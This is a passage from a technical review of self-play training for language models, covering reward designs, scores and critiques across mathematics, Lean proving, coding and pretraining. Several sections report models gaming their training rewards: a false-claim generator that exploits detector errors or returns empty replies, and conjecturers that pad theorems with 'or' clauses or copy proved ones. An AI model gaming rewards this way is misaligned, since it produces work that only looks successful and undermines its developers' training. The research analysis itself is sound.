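where the small model has seen only D_(t−1). Suppose the old text costs 1.5 units per token and the new text costs 1.8. The gain is 0.3, and the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If both cost 1.5, the loop is repeating itself. For a small model that fits the old data perfectly, C_t equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, so it can turn negative when the new text is less varied than the old.

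In the bare loop, C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, C_t fell below 10% of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. The stopping rule ends training after two consecutive rounds below that threshold. On average, this left the models with 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% for the best checkpoint, which can't be identified without the test answers. Stopping when accuracy on a labelled validation set stopped improving gave 47.0%, so a developer with even a modest set of labelled problems has little need for the new measure.

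C_t also does not measure correctness. Random characters would score very high, and so would a new kind of mistake. The measure worked here because these loops failed by becoming repetitive, and it might miss a loop that went wrong while its output stayed varied. Its alarm also came two rounds too late when the researchers switched from mathematics to programming halfway through a run and kept the old small model.

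Wang and colleagues then built a training method around the measure. It stops training early and gives more weight to questions and answers that differ from the previous round's data. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 48.9% for R-Zero. With neither component, the same loop reached 50.2%. Early stopping alone raised this to 52.5% and the weighting alone to 51.3%, so most of the benefit came from stopping early.

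### Repairs with outside material

When their loop stopped producing gains, Wang and colleagues added questions from public collections of mathematics problems, some of which were partly machine-written. They left out the answers, and the model produced and judged its own solutions as before. Its average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points. New questions were useful even without answers, presumably because they covered topics that the proposer had stopped exploring.

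R-Few, the method of Yu and colleagues, adds human examples throughout. It draws a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. The proposer sees zero to five of these examples before writing a question. The solver trains on the human and generated questions that it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

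SPICE, a 2025 system by Liu and colleagues, uses documents instead. The proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver has to match that answer. Even if the model was originally trained on the document, it will have retained only part of it, so the text can give the proposer an answer that the solver doesn't have. This creates a generation-verification gap without a stronger model. The proposer's reward again peaks when the solver succeeds about half the time, but success now means agreeing with the document rather than with other samples.

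The scores below are averages over the same nine tests. The second SPICE row and the DiagEvo row come from Wei and colleagues, and the others from Yu and colleagues. General-Reasoner's developers trained it on all of WebInstruct.

| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few | about 2,300 human examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
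| R-Few | about 11,600 human examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE, original scores | documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| SPICE, scores from a later paper | documents | 50.2% | 53.9% |
| DiagEvo | a separate 4-billion-parameter model | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger R-Few version beats R-Zero, which uses no outside material, by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one. However, R-Few also changed how the solver's questions are selected and added a short warm-up to teach the proposer the required format, so the human examples may not account for the whole gain. Increasing the human examples from 1% to 5% isolates their effect better, and it adds 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one. R-Few's narrow win over General-Reasoner on the larger model depends entirely on AMC. Yu and colleagues claim only that R-Few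 delays R-Zero's plateau.

The benefit of the documents in SPICE is uncertain. On the larger model, SPICE beats R-Zero by 1.7 points in its developers' scores but by only 0.1 in the later scores. R-Zero also differs from SPICE in its labels and reward, so neither figure shows the effect of the documents alone.

DiagEvo, by Wei and colleagues, records why the solver fails. A separate model compares a solution that reaches the majority answer with one that doesn't, and names the earliest difference in reasoning, such as forgetting to check whether a logarithm is defined. The proposer then writes new questions that test for the same mistake. The program also discards questions on which the second most common answer gets nearly as many votes as the most common one. For example, it discards a question if twelve votes split 6 to 5 to 1, but can keep it if they split 6 to 3 to 3. On the questions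 from round 5, the record of mistakes raised label accuracy from 65% to 72%, and the stricter vote rule raised it to 75%.

The researchers classify DiagEvo as needing no outside task material, but the model that diagnoses the errors is a fully post-trained Qwen3, which brings in whatever its developers taught it. For a compute-capped developer, that counts as outside help, though perhaps not help from a stronger teacher. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with one of 235 billion parameters raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's mathematics average by only one point. Even with this guidance, the mathematics average peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and slipped to 71.4% by round 7. Without the record of mistakes, it peaked at 69.5% in round 3.

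### Test-time self-play "without a verifier"

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) applies the proposer and solver to one hard competitive programming problem at a time, with no tests for that problem. The proposer, a version of Qwen3-8B, writes a Python program that solves a related, usually easier task, then writes a matching problem statement and test inputs. Running the program on those inputs gives the expected outputs, and the solver practises until it can reproduce them. After 50 training steps, the solver attempts the original problem.

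The experiment used 28 problems that the untrained model solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. Without any filtering of the final submissions, training raised the share that were correct by 35 percentage points. Majority voting did slightly better than self-play on the ten problems where the correct answer was already the model's most common one, but much worse where the correct answer ranked second or lower. Practice on related tasks can therefore correct a model whose most common answer is wrong, which training on votes cannot do.

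The phrase "without a verifier" applies only to the target problem. A Python interpreter determines the right outputs for every practice problem, so the loop is open, and there is little reason to expect the same result in a field where no program can compute those answers. The gains also disappeared on the nine problems that the untrained model solved 10% of the time or less. The researchers identified these problems by running 512 attempts at each problem against the official tests, so a user with no verifier could not tell whether a new problem was this hard for the model.

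The improvement also does not accumulate, because the system trains afresh for each target problem. Each problem takes 19,200 practice attempts. If these average 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them uses roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so a budget of 10^23 FLOP would cover about 16,000 problems.

### Writing, advice and other work without a checker

Voting works only if answers can match. Two good cover letters may not share a single sentence, so the model has to grade them instead of counting votes. Advice sometimes includes a part that can be voted on, such as the deadline for an appeal. But people often ask for advice on subjects where misconceptions are common, which is where training on votes makes a model worse.

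Spotting unsupported claims is an intermediate case, since a claim either follows from a document or does not, but no ordinary program can check which. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write false claims about a document and a detector to catch them, both from the same base model. The generator's reward rises as the detector catches a claim less often, but falls to zero if the detector never catches it. The generator soon learned to write true statements instead. If the detector wrongly flagged a true statement one time in ten, the training program scored it as a false claim that was very hard to catch and gave a reward of 0.9.

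The researchers responded by rewarding the generator only if its text lacked the known correct answer or mentioned people, places or other entities that were not in the document. The generator then learned to write empty replies or refuse to answer, so they had to add a penalty for that too. The system did improve, but it relied on human-labelled examples to start the detector, on reference answers, and on patches for exploits that people had noticed. Open-ended writing has no reference answer, and the judge might score flattery or padding as quality.

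*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role beside the proposer and the solver. Some indirect evidence also suggests that practice on questions with short answers helps with other tasks. The solver in DiagEvo practised only mathematics, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's average on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning rose from 33.2% to 38.8%. A program can mark the answers to those tests too, so the result shows transfer to other exam questions but does not show whether the model writes better letters or gives sounder advice.

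A more direct experiment would run a self-judging loop on such tasks for at least 15 rounds, then ask people who were not involved in the training to compare the results of each round without knowing their order. Judging from the fifteen-round runs, two or three rounds would be too few, because a method can still be improving at that point and decline later. If a round uses roughly the 10^17 FLOP of the mathematics loops, the computation would be cheap, and most of the expense would be paying the raters.

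## Experiments in which a program checks the answers

When a model's own votes or grades decide the reward, its mistakes become training data. A program that applies fixed rules does not share those mistakes. Researchers used such checks in games long before they applied them to language models, and the clearest success is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules, with no human games to learn from and no stronger player to imitate. Within 24 hours it beat a leading program in each of chess, shogi and Go.

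### How AlphaZero improves on itself

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to try out several hundred continuations. At every step it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average estimated result of the continuations that began with a, P(a) is the network's probability for a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search repeats a move. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives high probability and shifts towards those with high Q(a).

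Suppose the network gives 70% to capturing a pawn and 20% to a quiet defensive move. The search follows the capture a few moves further and finds that it loses the queen, so it uses 640 of its 800 tries on the defensive move. Training then teaches the network to give that move 80% without any search. The network also learns to predict the winner from each position. The next search starts from a better network and reaches better conclusions with the same number of tries, though the search adds only computation and no outside facts.

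Three features of games make this work. Because the rules are exact, the program can simulate ten moves as reliably as one. The rules also determine the result, so no style of play can earn a false win. The network can also play a copy of itself, which is always equally strong. Each side then has a chance of winning at every stage from random play to mastery, so the results stay informative, whereas a beginner who lost every game to a champion would have no wins to learn from.

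Games also don't need a proposer, because the opponent's moves create the problems. In mathematics and programming, something has to choose which problems to practise, and most of the difficulties in the experiments below come from that choice.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to programming, with one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. Hiding one of the three gives three kinds of task:

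- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output;
- write a program that reproduces several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Suppose a program reverses the digits of a number and adds one, so that 12 becomes 22. If the solver is asked for an input that produces 22 and answers 120, running the program shows that this is correct, since 021 + 1 is also 22. Execution therefore accepts correct answers other than the proposer's. When some of the solver's attempts succeed and others fail, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share that succeed.

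Zhao and colleagues report average gains of 5.7 points on coding and mathematics tests for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The larger models gained more, but comparing three sizes doesn't show how long any one model could keep improving.

*CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the proposer, includes a rerun that helps show where the gain comes from. Every row of the table is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the scores are percentages averaged over three coding tests and five mathematics tests.

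| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver and proposer, Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver and proposer, CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training only the solver produced most of the coding gain and all of the mathematics gain that Absolute Zero's reward achieved. The solver-only result comes from a single run, and the problems still changed during that run because the proposer and solver share the same weights. Even so, rewarding the proposer for difficulty seems to have added little. The mathematics gain is better evidence of transfer than the coding gain, because two of the three coding tests require the model to give a program's input or output, which is exactly what it had practised. But the mathematics gain was uneven. Under Absolute Zero's reward, the score rose by ten points on GSM8K's primary-school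 problems and fell by one on AMC competition problems.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Formal mathematics has a stricter check than a set of program tests. Lean is a language in which people write theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave a model 3,323 theorems in Lean, from school to undergraduate level, and tried to prove as many as possible over a long run. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that its developers had already trained extensively on Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

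- The conjecturer (the proposer) reads each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related theorem.
- The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
- The guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
- Reinforcement learning updates the solver and the conjecturer, while the guide stays fixed.

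The solver learns only from correct proofs of theorems that it solves at most half the time. The conjecturer's reward is a product, R = R_solve × R_guide. The first factor depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- R_solve = 1 − s, or zero if no attempt succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch;
- R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or zero if the sum is negative or complexity is 3 or more.

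The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains premises that its proof does not need, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the target is about the three sides of a triangle. The conjecturer writes a version that assumes the sides are in increasing order, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. With a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. If the conjecturer had instead added four unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, the reward would be zero, however well the difficulty suited the solver.

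Only Lean checks the proofs, but much of the guide's judgement came from people. The researchers ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. Stronger models also helped filter the theorems and teach the guide its output format.

To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once after C attempts:

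R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the initial share, C_mid is the midpoint, B sets the steepness, and A is the limit the curve approaches. Self-Guided Self-Play had a fitted limit of 67.1%, which the researchers describe as 7% higher than that of their best reinforcement learning run without new theorems. It passed that run's fitted limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

The reinforcement learning run failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these, or roughly 130, but it had made 8 million attempts by then. This suggests that the intermediate theorems helped the model prove targets it otherwise could not, but the comparison overstates the method's advantage. Besides the difference in attempts, the researchers selected these targets because one reinforcement learning run had failed on them, and a second run would probably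 have proved some of them by luck.

### The comparison with a 671-billion-parameter model

According to the paper, after 200 rounds the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. But the smaller model had eight attempts at each theorem in every round, or about 1,600 in all, and a theorem counted as solved if any of them succeeded. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem. Including practice on new theorems, the smaller model made 6.3 million attempts in total, compared with about 13,000 for the larger one.

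The smaller model also trained on its successful proofs of these same theorems. Bailey and colleagues report no results on theorems outside the training set, so the comparison does not show that the smaller model became the better prover. Testing both models with four attempts on new theorems would show whether it did, and giving the larger model 1,600 attempts at the training theorems would show how much the result depends on the number of attempts.

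The result is more impressive for someone who only wants proofs of these particular theorems, because a proof that Lean accepts is valid however many attempts failed before it. The run also did better than repeatedly sampling the untrained model, so training helped beyond what extra attempts alone achieved. The run produced about 6 billion tokens, which would use less than 1% of MIRI's post-training limit.

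But the fitted limit is also evidence of a plateau, although Bailey and colleagues introduce self-play as a method that can, in principle, keep learning without limit. If the curve for their best run is right, the method would level off at two-thirds of the targets and leave about 1,100 unproved, even with unlimited rounds.

The exact limit is uncertain. The formula assumes that a limit exists, and fits that ignored the last 30% of the run put it 1.6% lower. Some targets may also be impossible to prove, because software translated them from ordinary mathematical language, sometimes wrongly, and the final filter removed only those that a model judged unsolvable, keeping those it was unsure about. The limit is also specific to one small model with a guide that never learns. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to need a guide that learns which intermediate theorems help.

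### How the conjecturer degenerates

The researchers repeated the run without the guide, so the conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty. After about 4 million attempts, the conjecturer began to produce long theorems of the form "A or B or C". Eventually, more than 80% of its conclusions contained an "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's.

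Such theorems fit a reward based on difficulty. The solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving any one of the three, but it has to find the one that is provable. The conjecturer can therefore probably adjust the solver's success rate by adding clauses that contain no useful mathematics. Without the guide, the conjecturer produced many more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer targets at every stage.

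However, the guide had a modest effect on the final result. Removing it lowered the fitted limit by 1.6 points, to 65.5%, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the conjecturer the unproved targets mattered more. When the researchers removed both the targets and the guide, the new theorems were difficult but useless, and the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

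Leaving the conjecturer untrained kept it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the conjecturer could write and ran out of useful practice. This version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than the version with a trained conjecturer and no guide.

The solver can also stop the loop if its proofs lose variety. Under CISPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, this continued until the solver proved each theorem either every time or never. Neither case gives the conjecturer any reward, so it stopped learning, and the fitted limit was about the same as with no conjecturer. The loss of variety debated in disputes over pass@k can therefore also cut off the supply of new problems.

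### Rewarding problems for what they teach

Two problems can be equally hard and differ greatly in what a solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* tries to measure that difference directly. A gradient is a list that gives, for each weight in the model, how the error on some task would change if the weight changed. Let g be the gradient for a practice problem and g_ref the gradient for a reference task that the developer cares about. A small training step of size η on the practice problem changes the reference error L from L(θ) to

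L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η × (g · g_ref),

where θ stands for the weights and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Practice helps the reference task if this sum is positive. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. In a model with only two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a problem with gradient (4, 3) scores 0.8. One with gradient (0, 5) scores zero, even if the solver finds both equally hard.

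For coding, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions. The model never trained on these problems, but they gave the loop outside information about the subject of the later tests. The resulting gain of 2.7 points in mathematics over Absolute Zero's reward is also about equal to the standard deviation across CompassPlay's three runs.

In Lean, the method used no outside solutions. The conjecturer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient was to restate the theorem under another name. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct tokens that the conjecture and the theorem have in common. Near-copies fell below 0.5%.

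With this correction, the solver proved 2,031 of the same 3,323 targets in 150 rounds, against 2,010 with a pure difficulty reward, or about 61% in both runs. A difference of 21 theorems between single runs could easily be chance. The paper puts more emphasis on compute, because the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove 2,010 targets with the new reward. Once both runs are proving few new theorems, though, a small difference in the total corresponds to a large difference in GPU-hours.

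### When proved theorems would grow exponentially

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which a prover and a conjecturer would keep expanding what they can prove. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every possible prover finds them about equally hard. Their result needs five assumptions:

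- The process starts with some theorems whose proofs are known.
- After training on a sample of proved theorems, the prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a share ε of theorems of the same kind.
- A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can find every theorem linked to a given one.
- The network is infinite, and any finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it, at least a fixed fraction 1/κ of all the links its members have.

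If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability p, it succeeds on each linked theorem with probability at least p/2. A moderate number of attempts then yields a proof, Lean confirms it, and the prover trains on the enlarged set. For a conjecturer that moves at random along the links, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems within the prover's ability after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

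((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

Suppose every theorem has four links and the network branches like a tree without loops, which gives κ = 2. If training fails on 5% of theorems, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If it fails on 15%, the expression shrinks with t, so it doesn't guarantee any growth.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about links. Most theorems in any group lie near its edge in a tree, but in a flat grid most of a large group lies in the interior, so the guarantee fails. Chen and Li illustrate their definition with a family of problems arranged in a ring, where knowledge can spread by only one theorem in each direction per round. Nobody knows which shape real mathematics resembles for a language model. The assumption about training is also demanding, because it has to hold in every round, so the network must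 never run out of capacity.

Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem concerns only the number of proofs, not their value, so a prover could satisfy it with endless variations on one arithmetic problem. Chen and Li acknowledge this and propose a conjecturer that favours theorems from which many others can be reached in a few links. Bailey and colleagues' run with hidden targets shows why this matters, since it also steadily produced new proofs but got no closer to the targets.

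### Search and generated software environments

Other researchers have extended self-play to tasks with looser checks than Lean's. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions by consulting a search engine over several steps. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for related facts, and writes a question with that answer. The solver first tries to answer the question from the documents the proposer found, mixed with a few irrelevant ones. If it fails, the program discards the question. Otherwise the solver tries again with only the search engine, and the proposer's reward is higher the more often the solver fails.

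The irrelevant documents keep the proposer from asking questions that make sense only for the documents it has read. For example, a proposer that had read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those five but hopeless for anyone searching the whole collection. The check is still weaker than running a program, because a language model decides whether two answers match. The answers come from public training sets, so people supplied a fact for every question, although the paper describes the method as free of supervision.

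On seven sets of factual questions, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 22.3% to 48.7%. The same model with ordinary post-training started at 41.5% and reached 49.5%. Since both ended at nearly the same level, most of the base model's gain probably came from skills that ordinary post-training already provides, such as following instructions. A model with 32 billion parameters gained only 3.4 points. When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver, it was soon winning about 90% of its reward in the game, and its scores on two outside tests began to fall.

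*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write entire practice environments and then act in them. An environment is a program that presents a situation, responds to each action and awards points, like a small computer game. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward for designing is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. If the hint raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, this part of the reward is 0.35. It is zero if the model always masters the environment without the hint or cannot solve it even with the hint. The rest of the reward favours environments in which the model wins about half the time.

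This designer also degenerated when it had only its own output to draw on. It normally read samples from 15,000 mathematics and science documents, and without them it produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed set of environments made by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Training on that set gave an average of 53.0% on eight outside tests, compared with 58.3% for the full method. A version in which the model designed its own environments but kept no memory of earlier ones scored 53.2%. On these tests, an adapting designer of the model's own strength therefore did about as well as a fixed set from a stronger model.

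None of the eight tests appeared in training. Four are categories of generated puzzles, which resemble the practice games. Of the other four, two cover competition mathematics, one covers science and one covers programming. The table shows average gains in percentage points over the untrained model.

| Model | Puzzles | Mathematics, science and programming | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
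| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.2 | 2.9 | 8.1 |

Gains outside the puzzles were much smaller. For the largest model, they ranged from about one point in competition mathematics to 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions, which no part of the loop had checked. Environments for practising software tool use showed the same pattern, with gains of 3.6 to 13.9 points that were largest on the test most like the practice tasks. All these tests have fixed scoring criteria, so, like DiagEvo's, they don't measure open-ended writing or advice.

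## Experiments with self-generated data in pretraining

The language models in the programming and mathematics experiments had learned from enormous amounts of human text before self-play began. To get a better base model, a developer has to change pretraining, which would use most of a capped compute budget. Researchers have tried both generating pretraining data from scratch and getting more out of a fixed collection of human text.

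### Self-play from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two small networks, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes short computer programs. An interpreter runs each program and records its output as bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. Neither network trains on any text, image or recording.

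The interpreter imitates a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. For example, the program +[.++] outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each plus sign adds one to a memory cell, the full stop outputs the cell's value, and the brackets repeat their contents until the cell reaches zero. Every string of instructions runs without error, so even an untrained generator produces usable data.

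The learner minimises its average error on a sequence y of T bytes,

L(y; θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where θ stands for its weights and p_θ for the probability it gives to the byte that actually comes next. A learner that considers all 256 values equally likely has a loss of 8 bits per byte.

The generator needs a reward that favours useful sequences. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that the learner predicts badly, as earlier self-play methods did. But a program that copies random bytes from its input to its output would earn a high reward forever, because the bytes are unpredictable, and it would teach the learner nothing.

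They chose instead to reward sequences that continue what the learner has recently been learning. In round e, the reward is

r = |∇L(y; θ_e) · (P ⊙ (θ_(e/2) − θ_e))|.

∇L is the gradient of the error on the new sequence. θ_(e/2) − θ_e is the learner's weights halfway through training so far minus its current weights. P rescales each weight's change the way the training algorithm does, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item.

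Suppose a learner has only two weights, and ignore P. Since the halfway point, training has raised the first weight by 2 and left the second unchanged, so the difference is (−2, 0). A sequence with gradient (−3, 1), which the learner would predict better if the first weight rose further, scores 6. Noise with gradient (0.1, 5) scores 0.2. A sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient near zero, so it scores almost nothing. *CompassPlay* also scores practice problems by their gradients, but it uses a reference task supplied by the developer instead of the learner's own history.

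Each round's data also include old programs and small mutations of rewarded ones. To measure how much the reward itself contributes, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round. The table shows the loss, in bits per byte, of million-parameter learners on natural data they were not trained on.

| Test data | Random programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
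| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

With shuffled rewards, the method kept about three-quarters of its improvement over random programs on text, but little more than a third on photographs. Much of the benefit on text may therefore come from parts of the method other than the reward, such as the rule that spreads mutations across programs of different lengths and loop depths.

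### What transferred to natural data

The absolute scores are poor. A predictor based only on English character frequencies would need roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per byte, fewer than the small learner's 5.34. The DNA file writes the four bases in upper and lower case, with lower case marking repetitive stretches. A predictor that used only the rarity of case changes and treated the four bases as equally likely would need slightly more than 2 bits per byte, so the small learner's 2.29 is not evidence that it learned anything biological.

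The trend with computation is more interesting. As the researchers used larger learners, more rounds and averages over several learners, the loss on each kind of data followed a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A/C^α,

where C is computation and E is a floor. For text, the fitted α is 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text run from 0.048 to 0.099. This does not make self-play a faster way to learn English, because α describes only the approach to the floor, and the floor is higher for a learner that has never seen any English.

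Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with two kinds of fixed data. One kind came from random programs in the same language, with short programs more likely. Loss fell much more slowly on this data, so access to every possible program was not enough to match self-play. The researchers searched 164 million random programs and found none that produced a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The self-play generator had produced all four kinds by round 512, after about half a million new programs.

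The other fixed data came from randomly generated grammars, which produce nested phrases somewhat like those in a sentence. This data beat self-play on text and computer code, while self-play did better on images, music and speech. A simple grammar generator would therefore have been a better choice than self-play for training a language model, at least at this scale.

To check whether the generator improved, the researchers built several datasets of equal size, each from generator versions saved up to a different point in training. They then trained a learner from scratch on each dataset. Datasets that included later versions had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, and learners trained on them had lower loss on text, audio and images. Every learner saw the same number of tokens, so the difference cannot be due to some learners training longer.

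The learner also gained some general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string, look up entries in a list of pairs, and add two numbers without further training. Learners trained on the random programs or the grammars could not do all of these tasks.

Natural data influenced the experiment indirectly, because the researchers chose learning rates and other settings by the loss on text and DNA. Images and audio are therefore cleaner tests. The models were also tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Training a model of that size on the maximum of 34 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of MIRI's limit.

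Self-play can also prepare a model for ordinary pretraining. A model that started from a self-play learner with 24.4 million parameters converged on sound recordings after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million from random weights. On images, it took 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, so the main gain was speed. If the self-play run used its full budget of 34 billion tokens, it used about 200 times as many tokens as it saved in either case. The researchers leave out those tokens because one self-play learner can serve as the starting point for many models, but a developer training a single model under a compute cap would have to count them.

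### Facts about the world and general structure

Cowsik and colleagues explain their curves by splitting the data term of an ordinary scaling law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

- N is the number of parameters, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes.
- D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world or dataset, such as the capital of Peru.
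- D_u is the amount of universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying, nesting and counting that occur in many kinds of data.
- A, B, C and the exponents are constants.

Human text increases both D_c and D_u, while self-play increases only D_u. Suppose E is 0.5 and the other three terms are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total loss of 1.1. Unlimited self-play could remove the last term and lower the loss to 0.9, but the 0.3 for missing facts would remain.

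The researchers suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more human text, because loss falls at similar rates with and without it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not measure D_c and D_u separately, and other processes could produce similar curves. Taken literally, the formula also breaks down for a learner with no natural data, since D_c = 0 makes the third term infinite. D_c needs a small positive value, perhaps to represent what the learner picks up from the beginning of each test sequence.

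### New documents from related pairs

Human text may contain more than ordinary pretraining extracts from it. A research paper and the code that implements it can both be in the corpus, but pretraining treats them as separate documents and never asks the model to connect them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, try to make use of such connections. They first train a model with 3 billion parameters on human documents and then take three steps:

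- A program pairs documents on related subjects and discards pairs that share any run of 13 tokens, which removes near-copies.
- The model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first.
- The model writes new documents from human ones, and the researchers train a new model from scratch on both kinds together.

Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and a review praising a café whose baristas the post had criticised. The new documents are more than paraphrases, but in the smaller experiment 15.1% of them contained verifiable factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. The error rate in the new documents fell to 8.7% with five times as much human text.

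The table gives average accuracy on six sets of questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. The smaller experiment used 10 billion tokens of human text and trained each model on 200 billion tokens in total. The larger one used 50 billion tokens of human text and trained each model on a trillion tokens in total.

| Training data | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
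| Human text repeated 20 times | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Human text and generated documents | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more human text | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Human text repeated 20 times, 6-billion-parameter model | 50.4% | not run |

The generated documents provided a little under half of the benefit of having 10 to 20 times as much human text. In the larger experiment, this gain was less than one percentage point. The share was much smaller for predicting ordinary web text, where generated documents lowered perplexity by 0.02 and extra human text lowered it by 0.12.

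Yang and colleagues call the comparison compute-matched because each 3-billion-parameter model in an experiment trains on the same number of tokens. This leaves out the training of the model that writes the documents. In the smaller experiment, training that model took about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, as much as training the final one, and writing 75 billion tokens took another 4.5 × 10^20. The full procedure therefore used more than twice the computation of simple repetition. Training a model twice as large instead also takes about twice the computation, and that model scored slightly higher.

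No stronger model wrote text for the procedure, but a small outside model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, found the pairs of related documents by turning each document into a list of numbers. Yang and colleagues think the 3-billion-parameter model's own internal activity could replace this embedding model, which seems likely because finding pairs requires only a rough judgement of relevance. They ran only one round, so it is unknown whether the improved model would write better documents and improve its successor again.

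### Writing out the missing reasoning

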